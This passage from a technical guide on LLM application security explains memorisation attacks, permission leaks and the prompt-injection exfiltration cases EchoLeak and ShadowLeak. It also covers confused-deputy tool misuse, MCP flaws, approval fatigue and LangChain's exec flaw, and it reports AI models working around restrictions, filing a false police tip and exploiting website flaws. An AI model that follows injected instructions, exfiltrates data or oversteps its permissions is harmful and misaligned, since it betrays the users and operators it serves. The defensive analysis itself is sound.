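which multiplies the probabilities of the individual tokens, each given everything before it. A 50-token passage has a probability of about 61% if the model gives every token 99%, but only about 0.5% if it gives every token 90%. The standard test, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, describe it, takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

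*The Model's Language Matters* (2025) notes that attackers could extract individuals' names and addresses from GPT-2, a model from 2019. Later work, summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), found that memorisation increases with model size and with repetition in the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, a range too wide to be much use for judging any one model.

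*Private Memorization Editing* (2025) reports how often GPT-J, an open model from 2021, reveals personal data from its training set. When prompted with text from the training data, GPT-J produced the correct email address 16% of the time on average, compared with about 4% for phone numbers and 6% for web addresses. It produced correct data much less often under association attacks, in which the attacker starts from related information such as the owner's name. These attacks test what *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) defines as associative memorisation. Someone looking for a stranger's phone number seldom has the document it appeared in, so the association results are the better guide to that risk.

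A correct answer does not prove memorisation. Many work email addresses consist of a person's name and the employer's domain, so a model can guess them. Cooper and colleagues demonstrate the same problem with a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. The method works on a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but they got it to work equally well on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the training of their model, Llama 2 13B, had ended.

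Their remedy is to run the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. Suppose there are $N$ of these control texts, $W_1$ to $W_N$, and a score that measures how readily the model generates a text. The p-value of a candidate $s$ is then

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\left|\{i:\mathrm{score}(W_i)\ge \mathrm{score}(s)\}\right|}{N+1}$$

If 4 of 999 controls score at least as high as the candidate, the p-value is 0.005. Researchers who claim memorisation only when the p-value is 0.01 or below will wrongly claim it for at most 1% of unseen texts, provided the controls resemble the candidates.

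OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from that data. It did the same for about 1.84% of passages it had never seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were ordinary prediction rather than memorization.

The same method also finds memorisation that no attacker could exploit. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues calculated the minimum probability at which a 50-token passage from a book counted as memorised. The thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$, and even at $10^{-21}$ an attacker would need around $10^{21}$ attempts to see the passage once. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for sequences that a model is nearly certain to generate within a realistic number of queries. These sequences matter most for privacy, but the others may also matter in a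 copyright dispute over whether the weights contain a copy of a book.

Commercial models have guardrails against reproducing protected text, but these sometimes fail. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four such models. They obtained 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. This required a guardrail bypass for Claude and GPT-4.1, but not for Gemini or Grok. The settings differed between models, so the figures are not a ranking. Developers have since released several generations of models. The experiments covered eleven books still in copyright, and most recovered 10% or less. A famous novel is also unusually easy to recover because its text and quotations from it appear in so many places.

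A company that builds an LLM application has more control over fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on its own records. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measured how much personal data fine-tuned models reveal. The amount varied systematically across seven languages, so testing only in English can mislead. Repetition did not reliably predict what the models memorised. Personal data in document headers was among the most frequent text in one collection, but the models memorised it only when each training example changed the weights about ten times as strongly. Larger models revealed more even before fine-tuning, and for those with 8 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuning did not consistently increase the amount.

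Developers can remove duplicates and personal details before training, and train the model to refuse requests for verbatim text. *Private Memorization Editing* proposes editing memorised details out of a trained model. None of these methods protects a record as reliably as leaving it out of the training data. A model's weights have no access permissions, and every user queries the same weights. If the shop wants its assistant to answer questions about customers' orders, the assistant should look them up after checking who is asking.

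### Retrieved documents

Retrieval makes it possible to check whether a user is allowed to see a document, but it does not include that check. An application typically splits documents into passages, stores them in an index, and uses similarity search to fetch the passages closest in meaning to the question. The search does not take into account who is asking.

Suppose the shop's staff have their own assistant, which searches the company's shared files. A warehouse worker asks how the company decides on pay rises, and the closest match is a passage from a confidential list of managers' salaries. Unless something removes the passage, the model will use it in a helpful and accurate answer. The worker will then see the salaries without having attacked the system or known that the list existed.

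NVIDIA's AI red team, a group that looks for weaknesses in AI systems before release, has assessed dozens of applications and commonly finds three causes:

- The permissions were already wrong in the original file store, and the index inherited the mistake. Here the owners have to correct the source. The assistant makes the mistake more dangerous, because employees no longer need to know where a file is to find its contents.
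- The application read the documents with an account that could open everything and did not carry each document's restrictions into the index. The repair is to store those restrictions and apply the rights of the person asking.
- The permissions changed, but the index had not caught up. An employee who left the finance team in the morning might still get its documents in the afternoon. Faster updates shorten this period, and checking the source again for each question can close it.

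The application has to remove passages the user is not allowed to see before they reach the model. An instruction to keep them secret would depend on the model following it, and would have all the weaknesses of a system-prompt rule.

Write access to an index also matters. If an assistant searches a user's email, anyone who knows the address can add text to what it retrieves. NVIDIA suggests letting users exclude outside email or search it separately, but admits that restricting it can defeat the purpose of the assistant. For example, a user who wants a summary of the day's messages wants outside email included.

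### Other users' sessions

In March 2023, a software bug, not an attack or a fault in the language model, caused ChatGPT to disclose its users' data. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the bug was in redis-py, an open-source library that the company's servers used to fetch user information from a cache (a fast store of recently used data).

The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. On each connection, requests went in and answers came out in the same order. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed on the connection, and the next request could receive it. Usually the mismatch caused an error, but sometimes the leftover answer was of the expected type, and the server accepted it even though it belonged to another user.

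At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. Some users then saw the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly the first message of someone else's new conversation. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These details included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but never full card numbers. OpenAI believed that extremely few people had their data seen by someone else, because a subscriber had to open a particular page or a misdirected email to see it.

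OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, patched the library with its maintainers and added a check that cached data belongs to the user requesting it. It also searched its logs to identify and notify affected users. The check is the most instructive repair because it would also catch mix-ups caused by other bugs. Better refusal training or a prompt injection filter would have made no difference. An LLM application also has accounts, caches and billing pages, which can fail as they do in any other web service.

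### Connected accounts and the lethal trifecta

Permission checks do not stop an outsider's email from stealing the contents of a connected mailbox, for the same reason that they fail against the planted product review in the shop. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together make such a theft possible:

- The assistant has access to private data.
- It processes untrusted content, such as an email or a web page that an attacker could have written.
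- It has some way to send data out.

An attacker's text tells the model to find private information and pass it on. Ordinary features can send that information out. When a browser loads an image, it sends the image's full address to the server that hosts it, and that address can contain stolen text. An attacker who controls the server can then read the text in its log. A link that the user clicks can leak information in the same way, and a tool that posts to a public page can also expose it.

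Removing any one condition stops the theft. Without private data, the model has nothing worth sending, and without untrusted content, the attacker cannot instruct it. If data cannot leave, the model may still follow the attacker's instructions, but the result stays in the victim's chat. Similarly, Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that even a deliberately corrupted model cannot send data out if it runs on a machine isolated from the network.

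The rule covers only data theft by an outsider. An assistant that cannot send them data can still give the victim false advice or, if it has the tools, delete the victim's files. When the attacker is the user, they get the data in the assistant's reply, so the defence is to restrict what the assistant can read.

Developers usually remove the condition that lets data leave the system, because an email assistant would be useless without private data or incoming mail. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this attack, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because in web security the attacker can keep looking for the other 5%.

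Users can also recreate the danger by combining tools that are safe separately, such as one that reads private files, one that fetches web pages and one that sends messages. Willison also describes a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that met all three conditions by itself. It could read public comments from anybody, open private code and publish changes where others could see them. Information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go, is one way to keep more of these functions.

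### EchoLeak

Blocking the ways data can leave an LLM application takes care, as Microsoft discovered with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security showed that an outsider could steal company data through Copilot by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

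For the attack to work, the outsider had to be able to email an employee who used Copilot. Copilot then had to retrieve that email and combine it with internal material, which could come from the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites or Teams chats. The chat window also had to load images in Copilot's reply without the user's approval. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk. Ravia (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

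The attack was "zero-click" in the sense that the employee did not have to open the email or click on a link, but the employee did have to use Copilot. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the victim in Aim's demonstration asks about a subject that the email mentions. An attacker could make this more likely by covering many subjects, so ordinary use of Copilot would probably have been enough eventually.

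Once Copilot had the email and the internal material in the same input, instructions in the email could make it put sensitive data from that material in an image address. The employee's browser then requested the image, which sent the data out as part of the request. Four controls should have stopped this. The table explains why each failed and gives a fix based on Reddy and Gujral's recommendations.

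| Control | Why it failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that blocks prompt injections in incoming text | The email looked like ordinary business correspondence | Keep outside messages separate from internal documents, and do not rely on detection alone |
| A filter that removes outside links from replies | It did not recognise every way of writing a link | Permit a short list of safe formatting and remove everything else |
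| A content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images | One approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request | Approve only services that cannot forward requests, or send images through a proxy that accepts only signed addresses |
| References that show which sources a reply used | The model could leave the malicious email out | Have the application record and display outside sources itself |

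In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger recalls reporting data theft through images to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft responded that May with a content security policy that generally stopped Bing Chat from loading outside images. The idea was sound, but an attacker can still steal data if any site on the policy's approved list can be used to relay it.

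Rehberger's report also weakens the claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click attack of its kind. Ravia's narrower claim holds up better: earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or file, or could extract only limited kinds of data.

Microsoft took five months to repair the flaw. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports Gruss as saying that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim waited for the complete repair before publishing the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the relevant kinds of links and images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

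Microsoft reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak and said it had fixed the flaw before any customer was affected. SC Media reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the assessment in CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) comes to 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral are inconsistent about whether separating outside email from internal documents would have been enough to stop EchoLeak. They write that the attack "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects, but in their table of defences they mark using only internal sources by default as failing to stop the final theft. The first statement is right if the separation is absolute, because an email that never reaches the model cannot influence it. If users can override the default, outside email can still reach the model, so limits on outgoing requests still matter. The table is based on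 reasoning, since Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack.

Microsoft has since disclosed similar flaws. *CVE-2026-42824* describes one that could let an unauthorised attacker obtain information from Copilot over a network, and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describes another. Microsoft fixed both on its own servers.

### Theft from the provider's servers

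In EchoLeak, the data left through the employee's browser, where the employer's security software could have detected it. An attack called ShadowLeak avoided this by using an AI agent's own browsing tool to send the data. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that can read websites and, with the user's permission, their email for up to half an hour. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how an email in the user's inbox could make the agent send private information to an outside address.

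The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request went straight from OpenAI to the attacker without crossing the customer's network or appearing on the user's screen. The customer's web gateway and the monitoring on employees' computers therefore could not detect it. ChatGPT limits the images in its replies, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* says that Radware had seen no exploitation.

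Only the provider can block such a request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how the company compares each full URL with an index of public web pages, built without access to any user's conversations. A URL containing a customer's home address or a line from their email is unlikely to be in the index. If a URL isn't there, ChatGPT doesn't fetch it automatically, and either tries another site or warns the user first. OpenAI chose this check over a list of trusted sites because a trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to ignore them.

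This check is better than judging the site because it looks for the stolen data's effect on the address. It does not make the page trustworthy, and an agent's choice of public pages can still convey a little information. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says that similar protection covers Deep Research's searches and page visits. When ChatGPT detects that information from the conversation is about to reach a third party, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

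People who would be seriously harmed by a data leak can turn off some functions. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that disables Deep Research, agents and images in replies, and limits browsing to stored copies of pages so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The company introduced the setting for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting's protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack. However, administrators can still allow particular apps and actions, and each one that can send data out brings back some of the risk.

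### What makes a disclosure severe

The severity of a disclosure depends on how sensitive the data is, how many people it concerns, what the victim has to do and whether the data includes credentials such as passwords and access keys. The table compares four cases. The firm PromptArmor demonstrated the last one, an attack on Google's programming tool Antigravity, and Willison reported it.

| Case | Data within reach | People exposed | What the victim did | Credentials |
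|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | Chat titles, contact details, partial card details | Users active during the fault, including 1.2% of active Plus subscribers for payment details | Used the service | None reported |
| EchoLeak | Mail, files and chats that Copilot had retrieved | Copilot users whom an outsider could email | Asked Copilot a question | If the retrieved material contained any |
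| ShadowLeak | Contents of a connected mailbox | Deep Research users with connected accounts | Asked for research on their email | If the mailbox contained any |
| Antigravity | Source code and credentials | Developers whose agent read a malicious web page | Had the agent consult the page | Yes |

How sensitive data is depends on whose it is as well as its type. A delivery address is printed on every parcel, but disclosing it could endanger a customer hiding from a violent former partner. The assistant's access also determines how much an attacker can collect at once. A mailbox may hold years of medical, financial and family correspondence, and a model can search it for the most damaging item much faster than a human thief.

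The number of victims depends on where the fault lies. A bug in a shared cache or an index without permission checks can expose many people at once. An attack by email reaches one mailbox at a time, but an attacker can easily send more emails, so EchoLeak could have affected many people. Among the four cases, only the ChatGPT fault is known to have shown real users' data to strangers, although the other three let an attacker obtain more. A severity rating describes the harm a flaw could cause, and the actual harm may be much smaller.

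An attack that requires a click gives victims a chance to notice something odd, and many will never click. Attacks that begin with a routine question lack this protection, and security training for employees does little against them. After an attack, a company that sees a suspicious request can warn the people concerned, but ShadowLeak would have left no record on a customer's own network to investigate.

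Disclosed credentials let an attacker act as well as learn things. If the shop's assistant discloses one order, the attacker gets one customer's address, but with the key to the order database, the attacker can bypass the assistant and its guardrails, read every order and perhaps change them. The shop can cancel a stolen key within minutes of learning about the theft, whereas a customer cannot replace a disclosed medical history.

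## Unauthorised actions through tools

An attacker can misuse the shop's credentials without stealing them if the assistant will use them on the attacker's behalf. For example, the assistant could send money to the wrong person using a payment system key that stays secret on the shop's server.

### How a tool call gets its authority

A model only requests a tool call, and other software carries it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that this software is usually the developer's application, but Anthropic's servers run a few tools, such as web search. Developers give the model each tool's name, a description and a schema of the arguments it accepts.

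Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot to refund a cracked kettle. The model might request a refund tool and supply an order number, an amount of £30 and a card to pay. The application can check the request against the tool's schema, which confirms that the amount is a number and the order number has the right form. But a refund of £3,000 to a stranger's card would also pass. Authorisation is a separate check of whether the order belongs to the customer in this chat, whether they paid at least £30, and whether they paid with that card. Ordinary code can check these details against the shop's records without relying on the model.

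The call then runs with the shop's rights, because the application sends its own key to the payment company. That key probably allows refunds on any order. The payment company cannot tell whose words led to the request, so nobody will check authorisation if the application doesn't.

The refund function runs as the developers wrote it but with the wrong arguments, so none of this involves code execution. The same applies to a function that deletes a customer's account or sends an email from the shop's address. A sandbox would not help much, because the assistant needs access to the payment system to do its job.

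### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority for the wrong party. The name dates from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which gives a "nearly true" account of an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler. Tymshare had given it permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked only that the compiler was allowed to write there, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

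The compiler's code was correct until Tymshare added the permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and grant the right to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their debugging file instead of its name, and a customer with no right to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

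The refund assistant has the same problem as the compiler. It has the shop's authority over every order but should use it only for the orders of the customer it is serving. If a dishonest customer supplies someone else's order number, the shop's authority covers that order too. Under Hardy's approach, the application could create references to the customer's own orders at login, and the refund tool could accept only those references. The model might still choose the wrong one of the customer's orders, but it could not refund another customer's order.

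*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the flaw formally. Let $R$ be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for which

$$(s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{target}}) \notin R \quad\text{and}\quad (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R$$

The agent is allowed to use the resource but the user who asked is not, as when a customer names a stranger's order. This description doesn't fit the planted product review, because the customer in that session does have rights over the order. References created at login don't cover that case either. To cover it, the application must establish who requested the refund as well as whose session it is.

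An agent is also harder to secure than a compiler. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), its decisions are probabilistic, the malicious request can arrive inside a document, and authority may pass through several agents and services. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent forwards this request to a finance agent but leaves out the user's restriction that the task was read-only. The finance agent has valid credentials, so every login check succeeds and the payment service accepts the call.

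### Database queries written by the model

Some applications let the model write database queries instead of choosing from fixed functions. This falls between a tool call and code execution. A query is a small program, but the database runs it, and it can normally affect only the data that the application's database account can access.

Suppose a customer asks which of their orders are late, and the model writes this query:

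```sql
SELECT order_id, delivery_address
FROM orders
WHERE status = 'late';
```

The query is valid, but the model left out the condition that limits it to the customer's own orders, so even without an attack it returns every late order in the shop with its delivery address. Parameterised queries would not prevent this mistake, because they protect a query structure that developers wrote in advance, and here the model writes the structure.

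*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes earlier research on a chatbot whose database account could access all tables and run any kind of statement, although its users were outside visitors to a website. Telling the model to avoid destructive statements did not reliably prevent them. An attacker could also add a record to the database that made the chatbot tell other users there were no job advertisements. In Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's view, the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating the vulnerability itself.

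The best place to fix this is the database. The shop can give the assistant an account that can only read the orders table, so any attempt to delete records fails. It can also use row-level security, which applies a stored rule to every query. If the rule requires the order's customer number to match the logged-in customer's, the query above returns only that customer's late orders. The application must take the logged-in customer's number from the login, and the model must not be able to change it. Accounts that own the tables can often bypass these rules, so the assistant needs a separate account. A badly written query can still slow the database for everyone, so a time limit is worth adding.

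### Tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol

Many developers connect their applications to tools that other people wrote. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for this. An MCP server sends the application a list of tools with descriptions and runs the calls with credentials it holds. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that the protocol has no separate authentication for each tool, so an agent that logs in to a server gains access to every tool on it. A call also carries no reference to the consent that justified it, which makes it hard to establish afterwards why the call ran.

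*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,137 MCP servers and found that 2,846 (46.4%) had missing, cached or reused authorisation. Such a server typically obtains permission once to use an account, then carries out any request it receives, whoever sent it.

The harm from reusing a login depends on who can reach the server. It may be small if the server runs on one person's laptop and accepts requests from a single program. On an open network, the same design lets strangers act with the owner's rights. The 46.4% is therefore the share of servers with a weak design, and the share that an outsider could exploit is probably smaller. Huang and colleagues separately examined 87 popular projects and found 8 with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

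*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 39,884 repositories of MCP server code and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, about one per 376 repositories. At the time of publication, 67 had CVE numbers. The rate is much lower than Huang and colleagues' because the study excluded authentication flaws and looked only for three kinds of "taint-style" vulnerability, in which text from a request reaches a sensitive operation without adequate checks. Sun and colleagues also counted a flaw only if they could trigger it through a working agent.

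*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,856 tools from 100 servers. Only 5% of the tools ran terminal commands, while 44.4% operated another platform, so a survey of dangerous tools limited to command execution would miss most of the ways a tool can change something. Just 7% of the descriptions mentioned security restrictions or possible misuse.

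Shi and colleagues also gathered 53 known vulnerabilities in 45 servers, and 81% of the vulnerabilities were taint-style. One was in a tool that converts web pages to text. The tool checked only that it had received an address, so a request could make it fetch pages meant to be reachable only from inside the server's network. The developers' first patch was insufficient.

Shi and colleagues propose adding security guidance to the tool descriptions and having the model review its own calls before they run. With this defence, attacks succeeded 0.13% of the time on their set of 792 malicious prompts. The defence is easy to add, but it depends on the model following the guidance, and anyone who can call the tool directly can still exploit the flaw in the server.

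### Checks outside the model

Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. It rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list, Infosecurity Magazine reports. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an assistant that only needs to summarise email but uses a ready-made tool that can also send it. A malicious email could make the assistant forward the contents of the inbox. Developers could remove the sending function, connect to the mailbox with read-only rights, or require the user to review each message and press "send".

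The table applies four checks to the refund assistant, with invented amounts.

| Check | What the shop does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool | Permits refunds only to the card used for the purchase | Undeserved refunds to real customers |
| Per-user credentials | Limits each session to the logged-in customer's orders | Refunds that a planted review triggers on those orders |
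| Limit on amounts | Caps automatic refunds at £50 each and £500 a day in total | Losses up to the cap |
| Human approval | Sends larger refunds to an employee | Refunds that the employee approves by mistake |

The limit on each refund is weak without the daily total, because an attacker could obtain a thousand refunds of £50. With the total, an attack that the shop notices after three days costs at most £1,500. The application must count refunds still in progress, or several simultaneous sessions could pass the check before any of them reduces the remaining allowance. One dishonest customer could also use up the total and leave honest customers waiting for an employee. A smaller limit per customer would help.

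The effectiveness of an approval step depends on who gives the approval. A customer asked to confirm a refund would probably notice one triggered by a planted review, but this check is useless against a customer who is trying to cheat the shop. An employee with enough information and time could stop both kinds of refund.

### Approval fatigue

People often approve requests without examining them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably safe, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the figure does not prove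 carelessness.

A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. The software blog Hyrax reports that people in Anthropic's test caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain this fall, but it can hardly explain why people missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands near the start. An automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the comparison to justify making the classifier the default, so independent tests would be valuable.

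This may be partly because the prompts leave out what people need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

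In one study, 80 volunteers were asked to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer saw one of four types of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
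| Those details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Reorganising it reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The volunteers also had only 12 decisions to make, and half the requests were malicious. Someone who sees one malicious request in a thousand would probably do worse. Better prompts also take longer to review. At median speed, 100 decisions would take about 55 minutes with the last type of prompt, compared with 27 minutes with the short descriptions.

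People who face many approval prompts often turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so their approval may reflect a deadline more than trust in the agent.

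The alternatives to permission prompts have drawbacks. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative, an automated reviewer that users may have little or no control over. A sandbox can make many permission prompts unnecessary, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut their number in Claude Code by 84%. But a sandbox is better suited to work on files than to refunds, which have to take effect outside it.

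It is sensible for the shop's assistant to ask employees for approval only rarely. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) organises permissions around consequences such as spending, sending and deleting. With similar permissions, the assistant could look up orders freely and issue small refunds within fixed limits, and employees would see only the few requests that could cause a serious loss.

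### Unauthorised actions without an attacker

An assistant can also misuse its tools when nobody is attacking it. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on actions its models took on real websites.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, writing that it might have information about the case. The model had been generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police form was open to the public, so the model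 needed no special rights to use it. A browsing tool that could not submit forms would have prevented the false tip, regardless of the instructions.

The fake murder tip that an Anthropic AI model sent to Philadelphia police in July went to spam and never reached investigators. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. OWASP recommends logging what tools do, but logs limit the damage only if someone examines them promptly.

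In another case, a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. In some incidents, models went beyond misusing ordinary functions and exploited basic software flaws to run commands, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

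Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but this is hard to check because its report does not name the outside organisations. The company is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off internet access for all internal testing until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches these actions. Unlike the training change, this restriction works even if the model still attempts them.

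An agent's persistence also complicates human approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* explains that agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task after a user denies permission. This is often useful, but the user may have objected to the result, not just the action. The application should therefore apply the refusal to both. If an employee rejects a £60 refund, the application should also block two £30 refunds on the same order.

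## Code execution

With code execution, the attacker supplies the program itself and no longer depends on the functions that the shop's developers wrote.

### From a sentence to a running program

A language model only produces text, which does nothing until another component treats it as code. An attacker therefore needs a path with four parts:

- Untrusted input: the attacker's text reaches the model, directly or indirectly.
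- Model output: the model writes text that the attacker has influenced.
- Parser: ordinary code picks out the useful part of the reply, such as the lines between two markers or the arguments of a tool call.
- Sink: the application passes that part to an operation that acts on it.

A sink is a point in a program where data takes effect as code, a query, a command or rendered markup. Python comes with several. `eval` calculates the value of an expression written as text, `exec` runs a program written as text, and the `subprocess` module starts other programs. Each has legitimate uses but becomes dangerous when a stranger can influence the text that reaches it.

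This path is easy to overlook because the value that reaches the sink seems to come from the developer's own request to a model, and nothing in the source code marks it as an outsider's text. In an ordinary web application, a reviewer can trace the value from a form to the sink and see that an outsider typed it.

Refusal training and input filters act on the first two parts of the path. They make an attack less likely but have the same limits as any guardrail. A parser or sink that doesn't support dangerous operations is a stronger defence because it works even when the attacker fully controls the model's output.

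### LangChain's calculator

Early language models were unreliable at arithmetic, so developers had them write a short program and let the computer find the answer. A careless calculator application might work like this:

```text
question = text typed by the user
code     = ask_model("Write Python that answers: " + question)
answer   = run_as_python(code)
show(answer)
```

LangChain, an open-source library of ready-made parts for LLM applications, included a calculator of this kind called LLMMathChain. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) records that in versions up to 0.0.131, an attacker could use prompt injection to run arbitrary code through `exec`.

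NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* explains the mistake as a misplaced trust boundary. The design relied on the instructions around the user's question to limit the model to mathematical code, which would be safe to run. But the user's text was part of the same input, so a user could ask for different code, and the calculator would run it with full access to Python. The evaluator should have treated the model's output as if the user had written it.

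Several people found the flaw independently. Someone reported it publicly to LangChain on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA requested a CVE number at the end of March because LangChain had not promptly dealt with the problem. The exploit that NVIDIA found no longer worked in version 0.0.141.

INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) lists a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 for a flaw in a library. As NVIDIA notes, only services that included the affected component were at risk. A calculator application on a public website would have let any visitor run code on its server. On a student's laptop, the same application would mostly have received questions from the student, so the risk would have been much smaller.

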